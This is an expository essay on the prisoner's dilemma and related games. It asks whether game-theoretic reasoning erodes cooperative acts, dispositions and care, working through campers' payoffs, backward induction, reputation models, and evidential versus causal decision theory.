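# Game-theoretic arguments for defection and whether cooperative dispositions survive them

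## The prisoner's dilemma and the question about cooperative dispositions

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people each choose whether to make a sacrifice to help the other. Each does better by declining, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both help than if neither does. It is the best-known example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Most game theorists conclude that a rational player who plays only once should decline, but someone thinking about the other person may well see good reason to help. This conflict raises the question of whether an agent (a person, or a machine that makes choices) that can follow the game theorists' argument stops being cooperative when it applies that argument to its own conduct.

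Suppose Ana and Ben are strangers staying at the same large campsite. Ana has a spare bundle of firewood and Ben has a spare bag of rice. Each would get a dollar's worth of use from their own surplus and two dollars' worth from the other's. Both leave before dawn and will never meet again. Tonight each can either keep the surplus or leave it at the site office for the other to collect on the way out. Each has to decide without knowing what the other has done.

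A camper who gives loses 1, and the other gains 2. If both give, each ends up 1 better off. If neither gives, nothing changes. If Ana keeps her firewood while Ben leaves his rice for her, Ana gains 2 and Ben loses 1. The payoff table shows all four results, with Ana's payoff first in each cell.

| | Ben gives (cooperates) | Ben keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives (cooperates)** | +1, +1 | −1, +2 |
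| **Ana keeps (defects)** | +2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player cooperates by giving up something to benefit the other player, and defects by not doing so. In the general form given in a teaching script from the Cultural Evolution Society, a cooperator loses *c* and the other player gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. For the campers, *c* is 1 and *b* is 2. Other payoffs also make a prisoner's dilemma if they keep the same order, with the lone defector doing best, then mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, and the lone cooperator worst (here 2 > 1 > 0 > −1).

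One action dominates another if it has a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If Ben gives, Ana gets 2 by keeping and 1 by giving. If Ben keeps, she gets 0 by keeping and −1 by giving. Ana gets 1 more by keeping in both cases, so defection dominates cooperation for her, and the same is true for Ben.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. A camper who switches to giving while the other keeps drops from 0 to −1, and in every other cell of the table, at least one camper would gain by switching to keeping. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for the players. Here, both campers prefer the top left cell to the bottom right one, but neither can get them there alone.

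### Origins and repeated play

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute that had recruited mathematicians after the Second World War to study military strategy. They doubted that people would settle on Nash equilibria, and they wanted a game in which doing so would leave the players worse off. In January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play such a game a hundred times in a row.

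*On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) reports that the stakes were pennies and the payoffs were unequal. A hundred rounds of mutual defection would have earned one player nothing and the other $0.50, while a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation would have earned them $0.50 and $1.00. They actually earned $0.40 and $0.65, so the first player got 80% of the possible improvement over equilibrium and the second got 30%. The two men therefore cooperated often, but far from always. According to a story by the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), the mathematician tried cooperating first, Alchian was slow to reciprocate, and the arrangement broke down just before the end. The story is secondhand, but it fits the abstract of *Some Experimental Games* (Flood, 1958), according to which players in one of the experiments tended to start near an equilibrium and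 then look for a better one.

Flood and Dresher took the result as evidence against the idea that people play equilibrium strategies. Nash disagreed in comments they printed with their report. He pointed out that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, because each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The difference between one-shot play (a single round between people who won't meet again) and repeated play has mattered to later experiments.

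If the campers met for exactly a hundred nights and both knew it, the argument for defection would still hold. On the last night there are no later nights to influence, so both keep their goods. Since nothing done on the ninety-ninth night can change that, both keep them then too, and so on back to the first. Nash accepted this reasoning but thought a hundred rounds were too many for anyone to actually follow it through. He expected players to behave roughly as though they didn't know when the game would end, with "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end".

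The calculation changes if the campers don't know which night will be their last. Say they meet again after each night with probability *p*, and each follows a rule Nash described, which is to give until the other keeps and then keep forever. Ana can expect 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*) if she sticks to the rule. If she breaks it, she gets 2 tonight and nothing afterwards, so giving is at least as good whenever *p* is at least 1/2. Two entirely selfish campers could therefore feed each other for years, and an observer who saw only their exchanges might think they were kind. Nash thought it odd that the two players in the RAND trial missed chances to cooperate, and remarked that "one would have thought them more rational".

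He also suggested that experimenters who wanted to study single rounds rotate the partners and tell nobody what anyone chose until the end. The camping story isolates a single round too, since Ana and Ben leave in different directions and neither can reward or punish the other later.

Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, introduced the prisoners a few months after the RAND trial, when he had to explain the game to an audience at Stanford in May 1950. He wrote a one-page handout about two men whom the police hold separately on a joint charge. *Does the Prisoner's Dilemma Refute the Coase Theorem?* (Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García, 2014) reproduces its terms. If only one man confesses, he gets a reward of one unit and the other pays a fine of two. If both confess, each pays a fine of one, and if neither does, both go free. Adding one unit to each payoff gives the campers' table. Tucker's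 handout was titled "A Two-Person Dilemma". The phrase "prisoner's dilemma", which writers often credit to him, first appeared in print in 1957, in a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

A drawback of the prison setting is that "cooperating" means two probable criminals shielding each other from the law. Steven Kuhn's "Prisoner's Dilemma" entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (1997) offers a more innocent version. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either hand over their cap or keep it. If each values the other's cap at twice their own, the payoffs differ from those in the campers' game only by a constant. Kuhn argues that ordinary trade has this structure, and that any market has to overcome the dilemma or find a way to avoid it.

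### Two ways of deciding

Ana can use abstract reasoning and decide from the payoff table and the rules of the game alone, in which case dominance leads her to keep the firewood. Or she can use object-level reasoning and consider who Ben is, what the firewood would do for him, and what, if anything, she owes him. Ben has a bag of rice and nothing to cook it on. The wood matters twice as much to him as it does to her, and he has done her no harm. A considerate person who took these facts into account would probably walk over to the office.

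The table also shows that, whatever Ben does, he ends up 2 better off if Ana gives than if she keeps. The dominance argument does not use this fact, because it compares only Ana's payoffs. Kuhn describes two common readings of the game that reflect this effect on the other player. In the first, the game shows a conflict between individual and group rationality, because people who each pursue their own interest end up worse off than people who do not. In the second, it shows a choice between selfishness and altruism, although both players prefer the result of mutual altruism to that of mutual selfishness. The second reading drew moral philosophers to the game, including David Gauthier, who thought it revealed something about the nature of morality.

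How deep the conflict goes depends on what the payoffs measure. In his essay *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that the usual story asks listeners to pretend to be completely selfish, which people cannot do. Someone who would feel bad about sending a partner to prison does not prefer to be the lone defector, and so does not face the payoffs in the table. The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that game theorists already say the payoffs are "supposed to sum up everything you care about", including the other player's fate, but students keep mistaking them for money. They disagreed less than it seemed, since Yudkowsky was objecting to stories that invite this mistake. In the campers' case, the payoffs are only the dollar value of firewood and rice. They don't include how much Ana cares about Ben, so she can understand them correctly and still give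 him the wood.

Abstract reasoning does not always lead to defection. Amadae (2015), in *Prisoners of Reason*, a critical history of game theory's influence on politics, imagines five prisoners who face the same offer. A commando stays silent out of honour and training. A team member asks what is best for the pair, and stays silent. A "Platonic reasoner" argues that two people in identical positions must reach the same answer, so either both stay silent or both confess, and stays silent because that is better for both. (Proponents of causal and evidential decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice, disagree about whether this argument is sound.) An "assurance seeker" would gladly stay silent if sure the partner would too, but confesses for fear of being left alone with a ten-year sentence. Only the fifth, *Homo strategicus*, confesses because confessing gives a better outcome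 whatever the partner does. Amadae writes that most game theorists endorse only this last line of reasoning.

Amadae's larger claim is that students who master this material and come to think like *Homo strategicus* "will learn to limit their horizons regarding legitimate action" and will stop counting promises, fair play or solidarity as reasons. The more general worry is about strategic reflection, meaning an agent's game-theoretic reasoning about its own choices, dispositions or values. Ana might begin by working out what to do with some firewood, then ask whether she benefits from being the sort of person who leaves firewood for strangers, and then whether she would be better off without the concern for strangers that makes her do it.

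### Act, disposition and care

Those are three separate things for Ana to give up, and they can come apart.

She might give up one cooperative act, so that she studies the table and keeps the wood tonight but readily lends her tent to a stranded hiker next week. Or she might lose a cooperative disposition, a standing tendency to cooperate across situations, perhaps only with people who also cooperate. In that case she wouldn't lend the tent to the hiker or to anyone who came later. Or she might stop caring about other people, so that Ben's cold breakfast no longer gives her any reason to act.

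A change in how someone acts is weak evidence that their disposition or their care for others has changed. Amadae's assurance seeker defects but has a conditional disposition to cooperate, and would do so with a partner worth trusting. If Ana keeps her firewood because she expects Ben to keep his rice, a record of her choice looks the same as a selfish camper's. She may also have treated the night as a puzzle with a correct answer, as people sometimes do when handed a table of numbers, and come away with her disposition and care unchanged. Dispositions can also change without care changing. Someone who has been exploited repeatedly may stop lending things and still wish everybody well.

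Inferring care for others from cooperation is no safer. The selfish campers who expect to meet again keep exchanging goods as long as future exchanges are worth protecting, though they don't care about each other at all. An agent could reason itself out of all concern for others and still cooperate out of self-interest. So an experiment in which reflection leaves cooperation unchanged would not establish that the agent's values had survived.

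Acts, dispositions and care therefore each need their own test. One choice in one game, with and without reflection beforehand, measures an act, so a drop in one-shot cooperation after a few minutes' thought is a finding about acts. To detect a change of disposition, a researcher has to look at other games, other partners and later occasions, preferably ones where nobody has prompted the subject to think strategically. Care is the hardest to test. One approach is to remove the strategic reasons for helping, as in the dictator game, where one person divides a sum of money and the other has no move to make. Even there, the researcher observes only an act, and the person dividing the money may be generous to look good to the experimenter.

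There are four kinds of evidence, and they do not all bear on the same question. Theoretical argument can establish what an agent with stated aims and beliefs would choose, including whether it would keep its own disposition or values, but not how many real agents fit the description. Laboratory experiments on people can isolate a cause, because the experimenter decides at random who deliberates and who answers quickly. They usually involve small sums and a single session, so they are better suited to studying acts than dispositions. Comparisons between economics students and other students cover months or years of exposure to strategic thinking, so they come closer to testing dispositions. But students choose their subject, and those who chose economics may already have been less cooperative. Experiments on language models, the AI systems that produce text, allow more control than any study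 of people. A researcher can give the same model the same dilemma thousands of times, in terms of firewood or as a bare table, with or without written reasoning before the answer, and can retrain the model and see whether its conduct changes elsewhere. Such experiments can therefore test acts and, with more work, dispositions. They are much less useful for studying care, since it remains uncertain whether a model that leaves the firewood for Ben has any concern for him that it could lose.

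## Why the formal argument recommends defection where kindness recommends cooperation

Ana's argument for keeping her firewood is that she ends up 1 better off whatever Ben does. This settles what she should do only if the payoffs include everything that matters to her, her choice doesn't affect the chance that Ben gives, and what she does tonight has no later consequences. A camper who thinks about Ben instead of the payoff table will usually think of something that contradicts one of these premises.

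| Premise of the dominance argument | Thoughts that deny it |
|---|---|
| The payoffs include everything that matters to Ana | "Ben would have a cold breakfast." "I told him I'd leave it." |
| Ana's choice doesn't affect how likely Ben is to give | "He's probably thinking just what I'm thinking." |
| Nothing follows from tonight's choice | "I may run into him next summer." |

Suppose Ana thinks Ben will give with probability *q*. If she keeps, she expects 2*q*. If she gives, she expects *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. Keeping is better by exactly 1 for every value of *q*, so she doesn't need to estimate it. But this calculation assumes that *q* is the same whether she keeps or gives. If Ben were more likely to give when she gives, the advantage of keeping would no longer be fixed at 1. Decision theorists disagree about whether such a link is a reason to cooperate when her choice does not cause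 his.

As Kuhn notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dominance argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Ana does better by keeping, however kind or foolish Ben is. Another argument for defection is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so if the game has a uniquely rational solution, this must be it. The psychologist Colman (2003), in *Cooperation, psychological game theory, and limitations of rationality in social interaction*, points out that nobody has proved that every game has such a solution. The dominance argument doesn't depend on one, which is why most of the dispute is about that argument's premises.

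### How kind Ana has to be

Let *K* be how much Ana values a unit of benefit to Ben relative to a unit for herself. At *K* = 0 she places no value on his benefit, and at *K* = 1 she values it as much as her own. If she gives, she loses 1 unit and Ben gains 2, so giving is worth −1 + 2*K* to her, which is positive if *K* is above 1/2.

Adding *K* times Ben's payoff to Ana's own gives the values she would put on the four results.

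| | Ben gives | Ben keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives** | 1 + *K* | −1 + 2*K* |
| **Ana keeps** | 2 − *K* | 0 |

Subtracting the lower row from the upper leaves 2*K* − 1 in both columns, so giving dominates keeping when *K* is above the threshold of 1/2. Ana can then reason exactly as the game theorists do, without guessing what Ben will do, and take the wood to the office.

In the general game, where a cooperator loses *c* and the other player gains *b*, the threshold for *K* is *c*/*b*. If Ben had been caught in the rain and the wood were worth ten dollars to him, a *K* of just over 1/10 would be enough. So a person can care about somebody and still defect. If Ana's *K* is 0.4, she values giving at −0.2 and keeps the wood, although she would give up a dollar if Ben gained three. Her choice shows at most that she cares too little about Ben to cooperate in this particular game.

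Kindness does not eliminate prisoner's dilemmas either. Two campers who both have a *K* of 3/4 will exchange wood and rice, but they face a new dilemma if giving costs 1 and benefits the other by only 1.2. Each then values giving at −1 + (3/4 × 1.2) = −0.1, so neither gives, though both would be better off if both did. Such dilemmas exist whenever *c*/*b* lies between *K* and 1. They vanish only at *K* = 1, because both players then assign the same value to each result, as a commenter on *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* worked out.

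A fixed *K* makes Ana's kindness unconditional, because she gives no matter what she expects Ben to do. Many people are kinder to those who are kind to them, and economists model this differently. In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) measure the kindness of an act as what it gives the other person minus the midpoint between the most and the least the actor could have given, leaving aside wasteful acts. Whatever Ben does, he is 2 better off if Ana gives than if she keeps, so giving has a kindness of +1 and keeping has a kindness of −1. Each player's total payoff is then their material payoff plus the product of their own kindness, the kindness they expect from the other player, and a number *Y* for how much they care about reciprocating.

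If Ana expects Ben to give, she values giving at 1 + *Y* and keeping at 2 − *Y*, so she gives if *Y* is at least 1/2. If she expects him to keep, she values giving at −1 − *Y* and keeping at *Y*, so she keeps however large *Y* is. For two campers like this, both giving and both keeping are equilibria, and their expectations of each other determine which one they reach. Amadae's assurance seeker, who confesses only out of fear that the partner will, fits this model much better than the one with a fixed *K*.

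### Whether the payoffs already include kindness

A game theorist will object that Ana, with a *K* of 3/4, was never in a prisoner's dilemma, because her true payoffs are 1.75 if both give, 1.25 if only Ben gives, 0.5 if only she gives and 0 if neither does. Hanson made this objection to Yudkowsky, and it applies equally if Ana had promised to give or would feel guilty about not giving.

Game theorists and philosophers interpret that reply in different ways. On the revealed-preference view, which is popular among economists, preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when both are available. If Ana gives, she has shown that she preferred giving, so she cannot have had the dilemma's payoffs. By definition, then, nobody cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma. The philosopher Hausman rejects this view in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously* (2015). He takes payoffs to stand for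 "total subjective comparative evaluations", states of mind that combine with beliefs to explain what people choose. Ana, for example, prefers that Ben give rather than keep, but she never gets to choose which he does, so nothing she does in the game could define that preference.

Hausman's account is the more useful one here because it lets us ask what Ana cares about before she chooses, and then check whether her payoffs have the order that makes a prisoner's dilemma. If they do, and the other premises are true, keeping is the better choice for her. The reply therefore leaves the theorem true, but it also means that nobody can apply the theorem to Ana from a table of dollars alone. Anyone who reads the dollars as utilities (numbers that represent everything a person cares about in an outcome) is assuming something about how little she cares for Ben.

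This assumption is easy to make by accident. Colman defines payoffs as utilities but adds that "no harm comes from thinking of the payoffs as US dollars", on the grounds that this assumes only that the players are risk-neutral. But it also assumes that they are indifferent to each other's dollars. He later counts the many people who cooperate in one-shot experiments as evidence that game theory fails to predict behaviour. Some of them may have reasoned badly, but a participant with a *K* of 0.6 who paid a dollar to give a stranger two was doing what the theory recommends for someone with her aims.

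The same slip can affect what people do. A student who learns that rational players defect, and then keeps the firewood while still caring about Ben as much as before, has applied the theorem to a game she was not playing. The theorem gave her no reason to care less about him. Colman traces game theorists' idea of rationality to David Hume, who thought reason could find means to a person's ends but could not supply the ends, and *K* describes part of Ana's ends. If studying the dilemma lowers her *K*, something other than the logic of the dominance argument must be the cause.

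### The "true" prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky wanted an example in which readers would really have the preferences in the payoff table. He imagined that four billion people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a machine from another dimension, which wants nothing except more paperclips in its own universe and can use the same substance to make them. The two sides have never met before and will never meet again. Each gets one chance to seize extra substance for itself, but doing so destroys part of the supply.

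| | Machine holds back | Machine seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans hold back** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans seize** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Subtracting a billion from each human figure gives the campers' payoffs, in billions of lives. If the humans hold back, a billion more people die and the machine gains two paperclips. Yudkowsky specifies that the machine feels no pleasure at getting them and no hurt if the humans betray it, so there is nobody on the other side to be kind to. A decent person's *K* for paperclips is practically zero. Here, concern for others is a reason to seize the substance, because doing so would save people who would otherwise die.

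Yet if both sides follow the dominance argument, a billion people live instead of two billion, and the machine gets one paperclip instead of two. The dilemma requires players who want different things and who each give too little weight to what the other wants, but they need not be selfish.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives a less exotic case. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to spend. Both get 2 units of value from every dollar anyone spends on fighting global warming. The first fund gets 3 units from each dollar spent on cleaning the streets of Town 1, the second gets 3 from each dollar spent on Town 2, and neither cares about the other's streets. If both spend on the climate, each gets 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its own streets while the other pays for the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the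 other gets 20,000. In units of ten thousand, these are again the campers' payoffs, with 3 added to each. The money goes to the streets even though nobody at either fund need be selfish.

Ordinary kindness could still help the funds if one manager came to care about the other's town, but it can't help with the paperclips. In that case, a reason to cooperate has to come from one of the other two premises. When a reader announced that he agreed with defecting, Yudkowsky answered, "I didn't say I would defect." He had ruled out any future meetings, so his reasons concerned how the two sides' decisions might be linked.

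### A known last round

Hume described a prisoner's dilemma in which one player acts before the other, two centuries before anyone named the game. In a passage that Kuhn quotes, one farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by helping each other, but whoever is helped first has no further reason to return the help. The farmer who would have to work first foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests. The argument assumes that neither farmer values the other's gain, as Hume's farmer says openly: "I have no kindness for you, and know you have as little for me."

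This is a two-step case of backward induction. If the campers know they will meet exactly a hundred times, the same reasoning runs from the last night back to the first. The argument requires much stronger assumptions here than for a single night, because keeping every night isn't a dominant plan over all hundred nights. Suppose Ben gives until Ana keeps and then keeps forever. If Ana keeps from the start, she earns 2 in total. If she gives for 99 nights and keeps on the last, she earns 101. So what she should do depends on what she expects Ben to do.

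On the hundredth night Ana needs to know only her own payoffs. On the ninety-ninth she has to be sure that Ben will keep tomorrow whatever she does tonight, so she has to believe that he is rational. On the ninety-eighth she also has to believe that he believes the same of her. Each earlier night adds another layer of belief. Game theorists usually cover all the layers at once by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which means that every player is rational, every player knows this, every player knows that every player knows it, and so on.

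The result can look absurd even when both players can see every move. Rosenthal (1981) introduced what is now called the centipede game in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*. Two players take turns either stopping the game or passing. In a short version from Colman, each pass lowers the passer's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 10, and the game lasts at most four turns.

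| How the game ends | Ana gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ana stops on her first turn | 0 | 0 |
| Ben stops on his first turn | −1 | 10 |
| Ana stops on her second turn | 9 | 9 |
| Ben stops on his second turn | 8 | 19 |
| Nobody stops | 18 | 18 |

On the last turn Ben prefers 19 to 18, so he would stop. Ana foresees this and would stop one turn earlier to get 9 instead of 8. Ben foresees that and would stop the turn before to get 10 instead of 9, so Ana stops at once to avoid losing 1. Both get nothing when they could have had 18 each. Very little kindness is needed to prevent this. A pass takes 1 from the player who makes it and gives the other player 10, so anyone with a *K* above 1/10 passes on every turn.

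Backward induction doesn't always lead to the less friendly choice, however. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. With Rosenthal's payoffs, the chain earns 5 if the rival stays out. If the rival enters, both earn 2 if the chain shares the market and nothing if it starts a price war. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few rivals to deter the rest. But in the last town it has no future rivals to deter, so it will share the market. Fighting the nineteenth rival therefore can't deter the twentieth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. The chain shares everywhere and earns 40. It would have earned 85 if it had fought three rivals and deterred the other 17.

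In this case, the formal argument recommends peace where most people, including Selten, would want a fight. Colman quotes him as writing that he would be very surprised if deterrence failed, and that he had yet to meet anybody who said they would follow the induction in practice. Backward induction removes the value of building a reputation, whether for generosity or ruthlessness, so it has no special connection with unkindness.

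Step-by-step reasoning can lead to a similarly bad outcome in a single round. Conitzer and Oesterheld use the traveler's dilemma, a game from the economist Kaushik Basu, to describe two AI agents that jointly provide a service. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is that lower number, plus a bonus of 4 for the agent that chose it, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, they get 9 each. But if one drops to 6, it gets 10 and the other gets 6. Choosing 6 is better than choosing 7 if the other agent picks 6 or 7, and no worse otherwise, so a rational agent won't choose 7. Once 7 is ruled out, 5 is better than 6 for the same reason, and the reasoning repeats until both agents choose 0 and get 2 each.

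The example is meant to show that agents can share nearly all of their users' aims and still produce the worst possible service. But a little concern for the other player can be enough to make an agent cooperate. With the first drop, one agent gains 1 and the other loses 3, so an agent that gives the other's payoff a weight *K* above 1/3 would rather stay at 7, as long as it expected its partner to stay there too.

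### Doubts about the other player

Suppose Ana passes on her first turn in the centipede game. Ben's reason for stopping was that a rational Ana would stop on her next turn, but he has just seen her do something a rational Ana would not do. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger credit this objection, from the mid-1980s, to Basu and another economist, Philip Reny. If Ben can no longer rely on his prediction, he may pass as well, and if Ana foresees that, she has a reason to pass in the first place. Colman calculates that passing is worthwhile for her if the chance that Ben will pass is better than 1 in 10, since she risks losing 1 to gain 9.

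Colman suspects that common knowledge of rationality is an incoherent assumption in such games. If he is right, the proof that Ana must stop fails, but that does not show that she should pass. She can no longer work out what Ben would do after a move that the theory rules out. A more modest response is to ask what happens when the players have some doubt about each other.

Rosenthal asked people to imagine choosing between a sure sum and trusting a stranger. The stranger would then decide whether both got nothing, or he got a dollar and the person who trusted him got a million. Most would take a sure sum of less than a million, even when Rosenthal described the stranger as very sensible. In his own centipede game, he supposed that players usually make the better choice at each turn but are more likely to slip when less is at stake. With his figures, the last player passes 10% of the time,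 the one before 22%, and the one before that about 36%. The chance that each player will pass slightly reduces the expected loss from passing for the player before. As one reasons backward from the last turn, passing becomes the better choice well before the first turn.

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved a related result for a repeated game in which both players know which round is last. Suppose Ben thinks there is a small probability δ that Ana can only follow tit for tat, giving on the first night and then copying what the other player did the night before. Otherwise she is rational and selfish. If Ana ever keeps after a night on which Ben gave, he learns that she is not following tit for tat. Backward induction then applies, and both keep until the end. So a selfish Ana has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat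 player as long as there is enough future cooperation to protect.

Ben has a reason to cooperate. He can give until Ana keeps, and then keep forever. If she is selfish, he loses at most 1 by doing this. If she follows tit for tat, he gains 1 on every remaining night. So if *n* nights are left and he thinks the probability that she follows tit for tat is δ, he can expect at least δ*n* − 1. With a probability of 10% and 50 nights left, that is 4, whereas he would get nothing if both kept throughout.

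Kreps and colleagues show that the number of nights on which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. If we leave aside equilibria that both players could improve on by moving to another, all the campers' defections fall within the last 3 + 8/δ nights. At a δ of 10%, that is 83 nights, so the campers would be sure to cooperate for the first 917 nights of a thousand-night game but only the first 17 of a hundred-night game. The limit is loose, so defection may start much later.

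Cooperation can continue even if Ben knows that Ana is selfish. If she isn't sure that he knows, she will keep pretending not to be, and he will pretend to believe her because he gains too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* contains a similar result about the length of the game, in which a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation.

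Kreps and colleagues also tried a version with no tit-for-tat players, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other "enjoys" cooperating with somebody who cooperates back. Such a person resembles Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's reciprocator. Long cooperation is possible in this version too, but only if both players are unsure about each other, and even then they may end up defecting. The possibility that some people are kind can therefore give entirely selfish people a reason to act kindly.

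Kuhn is less comforted by these results. The same methods that allow cooperative equilibria also allow many uncooperative ones, and he finds it unfortunate that our ability to cooperate should come from a lack of knowledge rather than some further capacity. Still, the results greatly weaken the case for defecting from the first round, because that case requires certainty at every layer of belief. Real people lack that certainty, and in laboratory games with a known end they often cooperate until close to the last round.

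### No known last round

Backward induction cannot start if the campers don't know which night will be their last. Suppose Ben follows Nash's rule of giving until the other keeps and then keeping forever, known as "grim trigger". A selfish Ana then has no reason to break the rule as long as the probability *p* of another night is at least 1/2. She gains nothing by waiting to break it later, because her prospects on every later night are the same as on the first. The threat to keep forever is also credible, because once one of them has kept, each expects the other to keep forever, and giving would only cost them 1 a night. The pair of rules is therefore an equilibrium, and it remains one even after somebody has broken it.

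In the general game, the threshold for *p*, the chance of meeting again, is *c*/*b*, the same as for kindness. A selfish Ana gives if *p* is at least 1/2, and an Ana who will never see Ben again gives if she values his dollar more than half as much as her own. Kindness and the chance of meeting again can also make up for each other. If both campers have a *K* of 1/4, too little to make them give on a single night, sticking to the rule is worth 1.25/(1 − *p*) and breaking it is worth 1.75. They can keep up the exchange if *p* is at least 2/7, or about 29%.

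The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that backward induction needs only that both sides know an upper limit on the number of rounds, and human mortality seems to supply one. A shopkeeper who can make at most one sale a second and will not live a thousand years can't serve the same customer more than a trillion times. Both would defect at the trillionth sale, so they would defect at the one before, and so on back to today. Kuhn replies that the standard model also assumes both parties know the chance of another sale at every stage. If those chances eventually fell to zero, the shopkeeper and the customer would have to know today exactly when their final sale would be. Real people know that their dealings will end but not when, so their situation is much closer to that of the campers who might meet again tomorrow.

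But keeping every night is also an equilibrium, however high *p* is. If Ana is sure that Ben will always keep, she can't do better than to keep too. According to the folk theorem, which is really a family of theorems about endlessly repeated games, players who give enough weight to the future can sustain almost any pattern of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each gets at least what the others could not prevent them from getting. For the campers, that minimum is 0.

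For example, Ana might give every night while Ben gives only two nights out of three. She then averages 1/3 a night and he averages 4/3. If *p* is high enough and Ben threatens to stop giving altogether if she ever objects, she does better to accept the arrangement. So repetition allows selfish players to cooperate, but it doesn't make cooperation the only rational choice, and some of the cooperation it allows is very unfair. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* therefore does not treat either endless repetition or an uncertain end date as a satisfactory escape from Selten's paradox.

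Conitzer and Oesterheld add that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once, and that cooperation based on repetition can be brittle. They describe a model in which players on a social network hear about each other's defections. As conditions in the model gradually worsen, the largest group that can sustain cooperation drops suddenly from everybody to nobody. The campers' threshold is similarly abrupt. Two selfish campers can exchange wood and rice at a *p* of 0.51, but at 0.49 the threat of grim trigger is no longer enough to keep them cooperating. If Ana gives because she cares about Ben, her giving does not depend on which side of the threshold *p* falls.

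In their 1957 textbook, Luce and Raiffa called game theory "(conditionally) normative", because it sets out how people should act if they want certain things. In the campers' case, it recommends defection if they play a single round, their choices are independent and each values the other's dollar less than half as much as their own. If they play more than one round, it rules out cooperation only when the chance of meeting again is too low, or when both are certain of each other's rationality and of which night is the last.

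## Correlated choices and mutual prediction as reasons to cooperate

Suppose the other camper is an exact copy of Ana, made that afternoon, and the stakes are the same as before. Any reasoning that persuades Ana will also persuade her copy, so either both give or both keep. Should Ana give?

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act that would be the best news, counting what it indicates about things she can't affect. She gives, because learning that she would give would lead her to infer that her copy would too and to expect 1, while learning that she would keep would lead her to infer that both would keep and to expect 0.

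Under causal decision theory (CDT), Ana should choose the act whose causal effects are best. Her copy is on the far side of the campsite, and nothing she does will change what it leaves at the office. Whatever the chance that the copy gives, keeping is better for her by 1, so she keeps. She can predict that the copy will keep too and that both will end up with nothing. But if the copy is keeping, giving would have lost her 1.

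The two theories use different probabilities. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, EDT uses the chance that the other player cooperates given that Ana does, and the chance that he cooperates given that she doesn't. CDT uses the chance that he would cooperate if she did, and the chance that he would if she didn't. CDT's two probabilities are equal when her choice doesn't influence his.

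An ordinary Ben won't always match Ana's choice. Let *x* be the chance that he gives if Ana gives, *y* the chance that he gives if she keeps, and *C* = *x* − *y*. For a selfish Ana, giving is worth −1 + 2*x* and keeping is worth 2*y*, so EDT recommends giving if 2*C* − 1 is positive, that is, if *C* is above 1/2. In the general game the threshold is *c*/*b*, the same as for kindness and for the chance of meeting again.

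This reason to give doesn't depend on Ana caring about her copy. If the clerk tells her that the copy has already left the rice, her own choice gives her no further evidence about what the copy did, so EDT, like CDT, recommends that she keep the wood. She would still give if her *K* were 3/4. Real twins do cooperate more often than strangers in these games, but the encyclopedia finds no suggestion that they reason from their similarity in this way.

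### Superrationality

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, argued that the players needn't be copies as long as they are equally rational. Two schoolchildren on opposite coasts who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reason alone determines what to do in a symmetrical dilemma, every rational player must make the same choice. That leaves only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and since everyone prefers mutual cooperation, everyone should cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on each other to do the same.

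In 1983 he tried the idea on twenty friends. Each sent him a C for cooperate or a D for defect, which served as their move against all nineteen others, and *Scientific American* paid the winnings. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each player would have earned $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each.

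Hofstadter was dismayed, partly because even the cooperators had not used his argument. Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the dupe who buys the Brooklyn Bridge than the swindler who sells it. Another friend didn't want to go on record as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over the problem and wanted to cooperate, but defected because he thought his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's.

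With these payoffs, a selfish follower of EDT should cooperate only if she thinks each of the others is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely to make the same choice as her. Two players picked at random from the twenty would have made the same choice 56% of the time. Hofstadter could reply that his friends weren't superrational, but then a superrational player who knew them well would have defected against them.

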